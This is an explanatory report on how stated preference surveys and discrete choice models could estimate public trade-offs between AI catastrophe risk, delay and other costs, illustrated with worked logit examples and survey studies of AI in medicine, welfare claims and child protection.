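# Can surveys of public trade-offs guide decisions about AI risk?

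## Stated preference surveys and the AI decisions they might inform

A stated preference survey infers what people value from the choices they make between described options, which are usually hypothetical. Economists developed such surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river or an unspoilt coast, and researchers now also use them in health, transport and marketing. Some have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians surveyed would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

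Each future is a risk package, an option in a choice task that combines a stated risk with benefits, costs, delay or safeguards. Someone who picks the later package gives up ten years of whatever advanced AI would bring in return for a cut of 4.5 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. For that person, each percentage point is worth a wait of at least 2.2 years (10 ÷ 4.5). A trade-off rate is how much of one feature people would give up for one unit of another. A single answer only sets a bound on this rate, so researchers need many choices between varied packages to estimate it.

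### Why researchers turn to surveys

Economists who want to know what people would give up for safety usually look first at revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people actually buy, do or vote for. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the examples of smoke detectors and car safety options, whose buyers reveal what they would pay to lower their risk of dying in a fire or a crash. Wages provide similar information, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones. Of the 26 studies behind the agency's guidance on valuing mortality risk, 21 used wages and five used stated preferences.

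Little of this applies to the choice between the two futures. People cannot buy a lower chance of AI catastrophe, and a household cannot delay advanced AI for itself alone, because a slowdown would affect everyone, including those who did not want it. The risks also differ in size. EPA's regulations typically lower a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, while the earlier package carries a 50 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would strike many people at once. People may also care about strangers or later generations, and what they buy for their own homes and cars shows little of that concern. Elections are hardly a better guide, since a vote for a candidate who promises to slow AI is also a vote for the rest of the candidate's programme.

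The Covid-19 pandemic is perhaps the nearest precedent. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones treats this as a suggestive benchmark with many limitations, including that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Another difference is that people could lower their own risk from Covid by staying at home, but no such private precaution is available against an AI catastrophe.

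Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, describe stated preference surveys as the only known way to value changes in public goods for which no data on behaviour exist. That explains the demand for these surveys, but it isn't evidence that they work. The paper also records how contested the results have been. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989, the damage claim raised the question of what the loss was worth to people who would never visit that coast. Consultants working for Exxon compiled evidence that surveys could not reliably measure such values. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded by convening an expert panel, which published guidelines for an ideal survey in 1993. By 2011 the literature had grown to at least 7,500 studies, and economists were still arguing about whether the answers were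 credible.

### The methods and what they measure

In contingent valuation, researchers describe one change and ask whether the respondent would pay, or vote to pay, a given sum for it. An AI version might describe mandatory safety testing that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% and costs each household $200 a year. Different respondents see different sums. The share who say yes should fall as the sum rises, and researchers use that decline to work out what the change is worth to people.

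In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options described by a set of features, which the researcher varies. One task might set a two-year delay and a 3% risk against an eight-year delay and a 1% risk, and the next might change the delays and risks and add a tax. The method is based on random utility theory, which assumes that each combination of features has some worth to the respondent that the researcher cannot observe directly, and that the respondent picks the option worth most. The researcher can then infer from the repeated choices how much each feature matters to respondents. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports such an experiment on the ethical principles that people want AI systems to follow.

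Political scientists favour conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. They usually report how each feature changes the chance that people choose an option, without converting the result into an amount of anything else. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms held authority, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose the safety proposals more often than the innovation proposals, by 12 percentage points, or about 56% against 44% if both objectives appeared equally often. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two features, so the objective clearly mattered most to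 respondents. But the result doesn't give a trade-off rate, because the proposals didn't state how much innovation people would give up or how much safer they would be.

When a survey does specify a trade-off, economists express the answer in one of two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss or an added risk. EPA (2024) prefers willingness to pay as the measure of a policy's benefits. For AI, the choice between the measures depends partly on who holds which rights. If developers have the right to build as fast as they like, the relevant measure is what the public would give up for a slower pace. If people have a right to live without the added risk, it is what they would accept from developers to bear that risk. Either amount can be in something other than money,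 as when a respondent accepts a ten-year wait.

For risks of death, there is a standard way to report willingness to pay. The value of a statistical life is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In EPA's illustration, people would pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000:

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

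In a group of 100,000 such people, one fewer would die that year on average, and the group would pay $10 million in total. The agency warns that this figure does not show what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

### How a trade-off survey differs from a poll

There are many opinion polls on AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and find general support for careful management and regulation of AI. Respondents to an ordinary poll say how worried they are, or whether they support a measure, without being told what they would have to give up for it.

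In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes. These answers are beliefs about the world. A person who said yes may put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two, and may or may not want AI development to slow down because of it.

Questions about policy come closer to a preference but still leave out what people would give up. For *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), researchers asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Two people could both answer 7 even if one would accept a delay of at most three months and the other a delay of fifty years. A government considering a ten-year delay could not tell from their answers that one of them would object. Asking them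 to choose between the opening pair of packages would reveal the difference.

The Australian survey contains questions of both types. Noetel reports that in a poll question about whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first, 72% chose managing risks. The question about the ten-year delay is more informative because it specifies what people would give up and what they would get.

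A minister who wants to know whether a law on AI testing would be popular needs a poll, and repeating a poll over several years can show how opinion changes. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. This applies to trade-off surveys too, which also require respondents to understand small probabilities and weigh them against years or dollars.

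### The decisions at issue

A developer, or a government with power over it, can release a model, delay it, require a safeguard such as outside testing before release, or set a risk limit, a level of danger above which nobody may go ahead. Each of these decisions involves a trade-off that a survey could put to the public. Researchers could ask people whether a model's benefits are worth the remaining risk, how long a delay they would accept for a given cut in risk, and how much money or usefulness they would give up for a safeguard. For a risk limit, researchers look for the maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest risk at which people still prefer an option with a given benefit to going without it.

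In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company accepted a known delay for a safety gain that is hard to measure. A survey could help show how much the risk would have to fall for the public to consider a six-week delay worthwhile. The people who secure and test the model would have to estimate how much the delay actually reduced the risk.

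In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A survey that offers a choice between a 5% risk now and a 0.5% risk in ten years treats both numbers as fixed. If better safeguards could reduce the risk in two years, the survey leaves out the option that many respondents would want most.

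### From an answer to a decision

Researchers judge a survey by its reliability, meaning whether repeating it gives the same result, and its validity, meaning whether it measures the preference it claims to measure. If 80% of Australians chose the ten-year delay this year and 80% chose it again next year, the question would look reliable. But it would not be valid if half of those who chose the delay would vote against it in a real referendum. Johnston and colleagues consider the reliability of stated preference data well supported and say the dispute is about validity.

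The most direct test of validity compares a survey estimate with a presumed true value, such as one taken from real payments or real votes. Johnston and colleagues observe that where such a value exists, the survey may be unnecessary. No such value exists for a ten-year delay of advanced AI, so the evidence has to be indirect. The rest of this report uses that evidence to test five premises, all of which must hold before a survey answer can properly guide a decision about AI.

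1. **People understand the packages.** They grasp how small a 0.5% chance is, they know what "catastrophe" covers, and they accept the scenario as written. Respondents sometimes change it in their heads. Someone who assumes that a delay at home would only let another country build the same system first is answering a question about a different package.

2. **People have preferences over the packages.** Few have ever had to weigh years of technical progress against a chance of catastrophe. Some may work out an answer on the spot, and a different wording might have led them to a different one.

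3. **People report what they would choose if the choice counted.** Saying yes to a ten-year delay costs nothing in a questionnaire. Much depends on consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answers may affect a real decision and its costs. The gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real is hypothetical bias.

4. **Answers follow the size of the risk.** Suppose a person would wait ten years to bring the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and would also wait ten years, but no longer, to bring it from 5% to 4.5%. The second answer implies 20 years per percentage point. At that rate the first cut should be worth a wait of 90 years. If the longest wait the person would accept is ten years in both cases, the survey has picked up a general wish for safety, and no single rate describes it.

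5. **The resulting rates are a proper input to the decision.** A survey could measure preferences perfectly and still leave this open. The respondents may live in one country while the risk falls on many, and an average can hide a minority who would bear most of the cost. EPA treats benefit-cost analysis, in which it uses such values, as one input among several, partly because comparing total benefits with total costs takes no account of who gains and who loses. No improvement to the questionnaire would settle how much weight the average should carry against such objections.

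## How choices between risk packages become trade-off rates

To get a trade-off rate from the answers to a discrete choice experiment, researchers need a model of how people choose. The model's assumptions cause the most trouble when some respondents refuse to make any trade-offs.

### Building the choice tasks

Researchers first choose the attributes (the features that differ between packages) and their levels (the values each attribute can take). In a survey on AI, the attributes might be the chance of catastrophe (0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5%), the delay before advanced AI arrives (none, two, ten or twenty years) and a yearly cost to each household. Pérez-Troncoso (2020), in *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment*, recommends extensive qualitative research before settling the list of attributes. If the list omits something people care about, their choices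 will look more random than they are, but a list that is too long will confuse them. About 70% of existing experiments use between three and seven attributes.

Even a short list of attributes yields far more pairs than anyone could answer. Pérez-Troncoso's example, an imaginary medicine, has three attributes with three levels and two with two levels. This gives 108 versions of the medicine (3³ × 2²) and 5,778 possible pairs, so researchers select a small, informative set. A choice between a 0.5% risk now and a 5% risk in ten years provides almost no information, because nearly everyone will pick the first however they weigh risk against delay. Talebi (2024) derives this result in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* and also shows that which pairs are informative depends on the same weights researchers are trying to estimate. Researchers therefore usually run a pilot survey and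 use its rough estimates to choose pairs for the main one.

Many experiments also offer a "neither" option. In health research, this naturally means going without treatment. With AI, rejecting both packages does not remove the risk, so researchers have to specify what would happen instead, for example that development continues at its present pace with a 4% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise, one person may take "neither" to mean a world free of AI risk while another takes it to mean that development continues as it is now. If researchers leave the option out, people who find both packages unacceptable must still pick one, and their answer shows only which they mind less.

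Each respondent answers several tasks. *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) divided 60 tasks about drugs to prevent rheumatoid arthritis into four blocks of 15 and gave each of 982 British adults one block. Every task offered two treatments and the choice of no treatment. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) plans an experiment in which people answer six tasks and then repeat the first with its two options swapped, to check whether they choose the same option both times.

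### From choices to a rate

The random utility model divides the worth of a package to a person, its utility, into two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the part that depends on the attributes, and ε is everything the researcher does not observe, such as a passing mood, a misreading, or a concern the attributes leave out. The person picks the package with the higher U. Because ε is unknown, the researcher can predict only the probability of each choice. The economist Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a practical statistical method, and he recalls in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on earlier work in psychology.

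To get a usable formula, researchers assume a shape for ε. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, drawn independently for each option. Talebi proves that the probability of choosing package A over package B is then

P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)],

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the logit formula. Two packages with equal V each have a 50% chance, and the odds tilt towards A as V_A pulls ahead.

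Suppose that utility falls by 0.40 for each percentage point of catastrophe risk and by 0.08 for each year of delay:

V = −0.40 × risk − 0.08 × delay

One point of risk then does as much harm as five years of delay, because 0.40 ÷ 0.08 = 5. The trade-off rate is five years per percentage point. For the two futures in the Australian survey, the utilities are:

- 5% now: V = −0.40 × 5 − 0.08 × 0 = −2.0
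- 0.5% in ten years: V = −0.40 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 10 = −1.0

At five years per point, a cut of 4.5 points would justify a wait of up to 22.5 years, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile. The probability of choosing the delay is exp(−1) ÷ [exp(−1) + exp(−2)], or about 73%. The other 27% choose the earlier package because of ε.

In a real study, researchers start from the choices and search for the coefficients, here 0.40 and 0.08, that make those choices most probable. They need more than one task, because many pairs of coefficients fit a single task equally well. The pairs in the three rows below all predict a 73% vote for the ten-year delay when it cuts the risk to 0.5%, but they predict different votes when the same delay cuts the risk to 3%.

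| Utility lost per point of risk | Utility lost per year of delay | Years per point | Choose 0.5% in ten years over 5% now | Choose 3% in ten years over 5% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.035 | 8.6 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.0 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 73% | 38% |

With only the first task, even the 80% majority in the Australian survey supports nothing beyond the bound of 2.2 years per point.

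Only the ratio of the coefficients has a plain meaning. In a second population with both coefficients doubled, to 0.80 and 0.16, the gap in utility between the two futures is 2 instead of 1 and the share choosing the delay is 88% instead of 73%, but the rate is still five years per point. People in the second population may care more about both risk and delay, or they may care exactly as much and choose less randomly. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the choices depend only on the size of V relative to ε. As Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* describes, people choose as if tossing a coin when ε is far larger than V, and everyone picks the package with the higher V when ε vanishes. So a larger risk coefficient among Americans than among Australians would not show that Americans fear catastrophe more. Dividing each country's risk coefficient by its delay coefficient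 cancels the unknown scale, which makes the two countries comparable.

### Pricing one risk in units of another

The unit of exchange can also be a second risk. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*, asked 389 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to weigh chronic bronchitis against death in a car accident. They suspected that people find it easier to compare two risks than to compare a risk with money. Some respondents in earlier work had been alarmed by the idea of accepting a serious illness for cash.

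A computer program conducted the interviews. It used about 40 questions to explain severe chronic bronchitis, whose 13 listed effects included lifelong shortness of breath and having to wear a portable oxygen tank. It then asked people to imagine moving to one of two areas, both safer than where they lived. One early question tested comprehension by making Area B better on both risks, with 55 cases of bronchitis and 11 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 75 and 15 in Area A. More than four-fifths chose B on the first try. After further explanation, fewer than 1% still chose A, and the researchers excluded them.

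The next choice involved a real trade-off. Area A still had 75 cases of bronchitis and 15 road deaths, but Area B now had 55 cases and 19 deaths. If someone preferred B, the program raised B's bronchitis risk step by step until the two areas seemed equally good. Suppose this happened at 65 cases. The person would then be accepting four more road deaths to avoid ten cases of bronchitis, a rate of 0.4 deaths per case. If people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, this person considers living with bronchitis as bad as a gamble with a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of good health.

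The median rate was 0.32, but a minority with very high rates pulled the mean up to 0.68. The top fifth of respondents rated bronchitis as worse than death. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that some may sincerely think so, given how grim the description was. Others may have discounted the road deaths because they considered themselves better drivers than average, in which case they were not weighing the risks shown on the screen.

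The researchers also asked for values in money, which provides a check on the 0.32 rate. The medians were $457,000 per case of bronchitis and $2.29 million per road death. Multiplying the road-death figure by 0.32 gives about $730,000 for bronchitis, well above the $457,000 obtained directly. Viscusi and colleagues describe their results as internally consistent. Multiplying medians need not reproduce the direct figure exactly, but the gap suggests that the figures are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

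Risk-risk questions would suit AI decisions in which both options carry danger. A slower release might lower the chance of catastrophe but let more people die of diseases that AI-assisted research could have cured. Respondents could weigh those deaths against the catastrophe without putting a price on either. But the bronchitis study warns that its rates might not hold for large changes in risk. It dealt with changes of a few cases per 100,000 people, whereas a 5% chance of catastrophe is 5,000 in 100,000.

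### Maximum acceptable risk

Health researchers often report a maximum acceptable risk instead of a rate. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) set out the standard calculation in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*. When every point of risk counts the same, researchers divide the utility gained from the benefit by the utility lost per point of risk, then add any risk the alternative already carries. In the worked example, having advanced AI now instead of in ten years is worth 0.80 in utility (10 × 0.08). Dividing this by 0.40, the utility lost per point of risk, gives 2 percentage points. The later package already carries a 0.5% risk, so the maximum acceptable risk of having AI now is 2.5%.

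Veldwijk and colleagues compared two ways of finding such a limit. One was a choice experiment, from which the limit had to be calculated. The other, the threshold technique, is more direct. It holds the benefit fixed and raises or lowers one risk until the person's choice changes. Respondents imagined having a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. The table shows how much extra risk they would accept, by each method, for a treatment that cut that chance by 40 percentage points.

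| Side effect | Highest level in the choice experiment | Choice experiment | Threshold technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 10% | 50.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Serious infection | 5% | 14.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Serious side effects | 0.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

The methods agree within their margins of error on the two serious harms but disagree badly on the mild one. This is partly because the choice experiment showed no risk of mild side effects above 10%, and the researchers extended a straight line to reach the 50.8 in the second column, about five times that maximum. Utility fell by 0.21 between the 5% and 10% levels, or 0.042 per point, while the cut in arthritis risk was worth about 2.0. Dividing 2.0 by 0.042 gives roughly 48 points, which is close to the published figure, allowing for rounding. A weakness of the threshold technique is that the starting level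 may anchor people's answers. For AI, a choice experiment with catastrophe risks of up to 5% could not support a risk limit of 10%.

Limits for separate risks also cannot be set independently because, as Fairchild and colleagues point out, each limit trades the whole benefit against one risk. Suppose a regulator decides that having AI ten years sooner justifies 2 extra points of catastrophe risk, then allows 2 points for accidents and another 2 for misuse. The public would face 4 extra points for a benefit that justifies only 2. If people dislike both dangers equally, the two allowances together must not exceed 2 points.

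### What conjoint studies report instead

Political scientists usually summarise the choices without a utility model. A marginal mean is the share of packages with a given level that people choose, averaged over whatever else the packages contain. The average marginal component effect is the change in that share when one level replaces another.

Both figures depend on the other levels in the survey. If the population from the worked example sees pairs drawn at random from two risks (0.5% and 5%) and two delays (none and ten years), people will choose 67% of the packages with the lower risk and 33% of those with the higher risk, an effect of 34 percentage points. If the longer delay is forty years instead of ten, the effect of the same cut in risk falls to 23 points, even though people's preferences are the same and the trade-off rate is still five years per percentage point of risk. The effect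 falls because people make more of their choices to avoid the forty-year delay, so fewer depend on the difference in risk.

Because the component effect is an average, it also combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, a criticism Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes from Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik. Suppose a strict safety rule makes 40% of people 90 points more likely to choose a package and the other 60% 20 points less likely. The average effect is +24 points, even though most people oppose the rule. Defenders of the measure reply, correctly, that it describes the effect on an option's share of all choices, but a minister would be wrong to read +24 as majority support.

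Labels without quantities, such as "safety" in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, cause a separate problem because respondents may read different amounts into them. One respondent may have taken "safety" to mean a cut in risk from 5% to 4%, and another a cut from 5% to 0.5%. With the coefficients used above, the label would be worth 0.4 to the first and 1.8 to the second, even though both value each point of risk reduction equally. The researcher sees only an average of the two and doesn't know how many points to divide it by.

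Vague wording may even change which attribute seems to matter most. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that Ploug and colleagues, who described the accuracy of medical AI in phrases such as "somewhat better", found that people cared more about human involvement and explanations than about accuracy. Other studies of AI in medicine and in government found that accuracy mattered most. The topics and samples also differed, so the wording is only a possible cause. The social care experiment uses counts instead. Respondents learn that social workers alone miss 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred, and that a given tool would reduce this by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Researchers can then estimate how many missed children people would tolerate in exchange for a tool whose workings are public.

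### Where the model can misdescribe people

The formula for V assumes that people weigh every attribute, but some look at only one or two. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) lists this among the known limits of showing options in a table. Suppose 30% of respondents ignore delay and everyone else trades at five years per point. The average delay coefficient drops from 0.08 to about 0.056, and the estimated rate rises to about seven years per point. A reader would wrongly conclude that the public is unusually patient, because the estimate includes respondents who ignored delay.

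A straight-line formula also assumes that a cut from 5% to 4.5% is worth as much as a cut from 0.5% to zero. This follows if people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but someone might well give up more to eliminate a risk entirely. Fairchild and colleagues use three sets of made-up weights to show how much this assumption matters. In each set, raising a risk from 0% to 15% lowers utility by 7.5 units. For a benefit worth 5 units, the maximum acceptable risk is 10% if every percentage point lowers utility equally, 4.5% if the early points lower it most, and about 12% if the later points do.

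Researchers can relax the straight-line assumption by estimating a separate coefficient for each risk level, though this requires more data. Veldwijk and colleagues report that Gonzalez and Boeri (2021), in *The impact of the risk functional form assumptions on maximum acceptable risk*, obtained higher limits on acceptable risk with a straight line than with separate levels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Van Houtven, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Eliciting Benefit–Risk Preferences and Probability-Weighted Utility Using Choice-Format Conjoint Analysis*, go further by using people's choices to estimate how they weight probabilities. Neither method helps if people barely respond to the size of the probability, which is a form of scope neglect.

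The simple logit model gives everybody the same coefficients. Suppose half the public would wait nine years for each percentage point of risk removed and the other half only one. The average is five years, which fits neither half. With a delay coefficient of 0.08 in both halves, 92% of the patient half and 39% of the impatient half would choose a 0.5% risk in ten years over a 5% risk now. That is 66% overall, but the average coefficients predict 73%.

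The same model predicts poorly when options are similar. It implies that the odds of choosing one package over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Adding a second ten-year delay that differs only in which agency supervises it therefore lowers the predicted share for "5% now" from 27% to 16%. But most people who wanted AI now would presumably still want it, and the two delay plans would split the remaining votes.

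Mixed logit models deal with both problems by letting the coefficients vary from person to person. The researcher assumes a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its average and spread. According to Talebi, a mixed logit can in theory come as close as one likes to any pattern of choices that a random utility model allows. However, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) shows that some widely used versions, with linear utilities and only a few observed characteristics, are not flexible enough to do so.

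The assumed distribution can also imply preferences that nobody holds. In the arthritis study, the coefficient on the chance of disease averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the coefficient followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of people would prefer a higher chance of arthritis. Trade-off rates can also come out as an enormous number of years, because calculating them means dividing by a delay coefficient that may be close to zero. Some researchers therefore estimate the distribution of the rate directly, an option in the software that *logitr* (2022) describes.

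Latent class models instead treat the population as a few groups, each with its own coefficients. The researcher estimates each group's size and preferences. Veldwijk and colleagues found five groups in the arthritis data. Of the personal characteristics they tested, only confidence with numbers helped predict which group a person belonged to.

### People who refuse to trade

Some respondents will refuse any added chance of catastrophe. They have no trade-off rate, since no number of years would compensate them for a point of risk. They always choose the package with the lowest risk.

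Even a few respondents who always take the lower risk can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that 10% of respondents do this and the other 90% trade at five years per point, as in the worked example. In the two tasks from the earlier table, the share choosing the delay rises from 73% to 76% and from 50% to 55%. A simple logit model fits these shares with coefficients of about 0.376 and 0.055, which gives a rate of 6.8 years per point. This is more than a third above the rate for the 90%, and it doesn't describe the other 10% either, because they choose the lower risk whatever the delay.

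A mixed logit with a bell curve is a poor fit for a cluster of people with extreme views at one end. It has to widen the curve at both ends to include them, which wrongly implies that some people don't mind catastrophe. A latent class model can put the refusers in their own group. The researcher could then report that 10% accepted no trade on offer and that the rest traded at five years per point, which is far more useful to a decision-maker than the single figure of 6.8. But such models generally need large samples.

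It is also hard to tell who would refuse any trade. Someone who picks the lower risk in both of those tasks has shown only that they would wait at least five years per point (10 ÷ 2). To find out whether they would ever trade, the survey has to offer a long delay for a small reduction in risk, such as fifty years for a tenth of a point.

Viscusi and colleagues encountered this problem and excluded the people concerned. In their comparison of bronchitis with road deaths, 102 of the 389 respondents failed at least one consistency check. The largest group, 53 people, had kept choosing the same area until the last question, where the other area was at least as good on both risks. The researchers acknowledged that these people might have held views too extreme for the program to measure. The median of 0.32 therefore describes those who were willing to trade within the range offered. Excluding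 people like this is a more serious problem in a survey on catastrophic risk, because those who reject the risk outright are the most likely to object to the decision.

Refusal is not always a settled conviction, either. In the arthritis study, 47 people chose no treatment in all 15 tasks of the choice experiment, and 27 turned down every risk under the threshold technique. Only 12 people did both, so more than half of those who refused all risk in one format accepted some in the other, within the same half-hour survey.

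## What surveys on particular uses of AI have found

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to particular uses of AI, such as planning a cancer treatment or deciding a benefit claim. The possible harm is limited and the trade-offs are concrete, so these studies show how the methods perform under favourable conditions.

### Medicine

In 2021, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 Danes to choose between AI systems for use in hospitals (*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*). They measured each attribute's importance as the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. Whether a physician was responsible for the final decision accounted for 46.8%, explainability for 27.3%, testing for bias for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%.

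Every AI system in the survey performed at least as well as a physician, because the researchers assumed that no hospital would introduce a worse one. Performance would almost certainly have counted for more if some systems had made more mistakes than a physician, so the result doesn't show that Danes care little whether medical AI is right.

An Australian experiment on radiation therapy did include worse performance. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, in *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), asked 533 people to choose between AI systems that differed in accuracy, medical oversight, cost to the patient, time to treatment and use of patient data. Respondents valued accuracy most, followed by faster treatment, and preferred systems that assist doctors to fully autonomous ones. These averages combine four groups with different preferences.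 About 7% of respondents objected to autonomy more strongly than to anything else, while another 9% chose mainly on cost. Some of those who chose mainly on cost may have been protesting against any charge, since radiation therapy in Australia is usually free or subsidised.

The prices from this experiment are much less convincing. The team could not put a price on accuracy because that would have meant extrapolating beyond the survey's highest cost of A$100, according to *Valuing Digital Health* (Lewandowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the version submitted to the journal. The thesis does report A$79 for the difference between assistive and autonomous systems and A$2 for a requirement to obtain consent before using patients' data. But the coefficients behind these prices are almost the same size, 0.24 and 0.29, so the prices should be similar too. The text also describes the A$79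 as a premium for autonomy, although the negative coefficient means that respondents disliked autonomy.

The accuracy results are also puzzling. In the thesis, an AI that "sometimes misses cancer" scores higher than one that is as good as clinicians, which hardly any patient can have wanted. The coefficients would be in a sensible order if the labels had slipped by one level, but the wording may also have confused people, because none of the levels gave a number of missed cancers or false alarms. *Quantifying Accuracy and Cost in Public Preferences for Artificial Intelligence*, a letter about the study by Cheng and Yu, also suggests clarifications that would make the study easier to interpret.

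*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies containing 28 choice experiments, supports the main finding about accuracy. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 applications covered. One exception was a Singaporean study of 596 people in which responsibility came first, as it had in Denmark. The rankings also depend on how the experiments are designed. In one Chinese experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis varied by only half an hour, so accuracy had far more room to affect choices.

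Zhang and colleagues also checked how fully the studies described their methods. On average, the studies reported 84% of the 26 items on a standard checklist, but only 14 of the 27 reported how they had randomised the survey. Only one of the 28 experiments examined whether some respondents chose more randomly than others, which can be mistaken for a difference in preferences. A high score shows only that researchers wrote down what they did. The review includes the Australian team's survey of the public and its earlier survey of health professionals, but gives the A$79 as US$79.

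### Welfare, social care and law

The clearest trade-off rates come from surveys about welfare claims. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that handles benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more claims. In two of the three studies, people rated their preference for each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, they chose one AI program from each pair they were shown.

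In the first study, Americans accepted 2.4% more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and the British accepted 5% more. Both groups accepted almost the same increase for each 1% cut in the wait, because a week was a larger share of the usual wait in the British survey (four weeks) than in the American one (eight weeks).

| Study | Usual wait | One week as a share of the wait | Extra wrongful rejections accepted per week saved | Per 1% cut in the wait |
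|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ratings | 8 weeks | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.19% |
| Britain, ratings | 4 weeks | 25% | 5% | 0.20% |
| US, choices | 40 working days | 12.5% | about 2.5% | about 0.2% |

This may be partly chance, since the countries, benefits and ranges of error also differed. But if people respond to the share of the wait they save, a rate per week from one benefit cannot be applied to another with a longer wait.

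The error figures are harder to interpret than the weeks saved. "5% more false rejections" could mean five more in every 100 claims, or 105 mistakes where there used to be 100. Only the choice study removed this ambiguity, by stating that public servants wrongly reject 30% of claims and that an increase of 10% would make this 33%. In that study, a week saved was worth a rise of about 0.75 percentage points, or 750 more wrongful rejections per 100,000 claims. If the 2.4% in the first study meant percentage points, the equivalent figure would be 2,400.

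Even a precise rate of trade-off between speed and accuracy would not show that people accept the AI. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average British rating was 45.4, slightly in favour of humans. At the British rate, a program that saves a week and makes 5% more errors would be about as unpopular as one that matches public servants on both. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a human made no significant difference.

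Claimants were also less willing than others to let AI decide, by 5.9 points out of 100 in the American ratings and 5.7 in the British. In the choice study, they gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did, although claimants are the ones who wait for a decision. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A representative American sample has about four non-claimants for every claimant, so its average mostly reflects the views of people with no claim at stake.

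Child protection involves two errors that harm different people. *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes the experiment by Bogiatzis-Gibbons, planned for 2,211 British adults, but gives no results. Respondents learn how many at-risk children social workers miss, and that social workers needlessly investigate 10 safe children in every 100 referred. The AI programs on offer differ in how much they reduce each error, in how open their workings are, and in whether they only advise the social worker or make a preliminary decision that the social worker must override. The design would therefore show how many needless investigations, and how many missed children, people would accept in return for each safeguard. For example, someone might accept five more needless investigations per 100 referrals, but no more missed children, in return for a program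 that the public can inspect.

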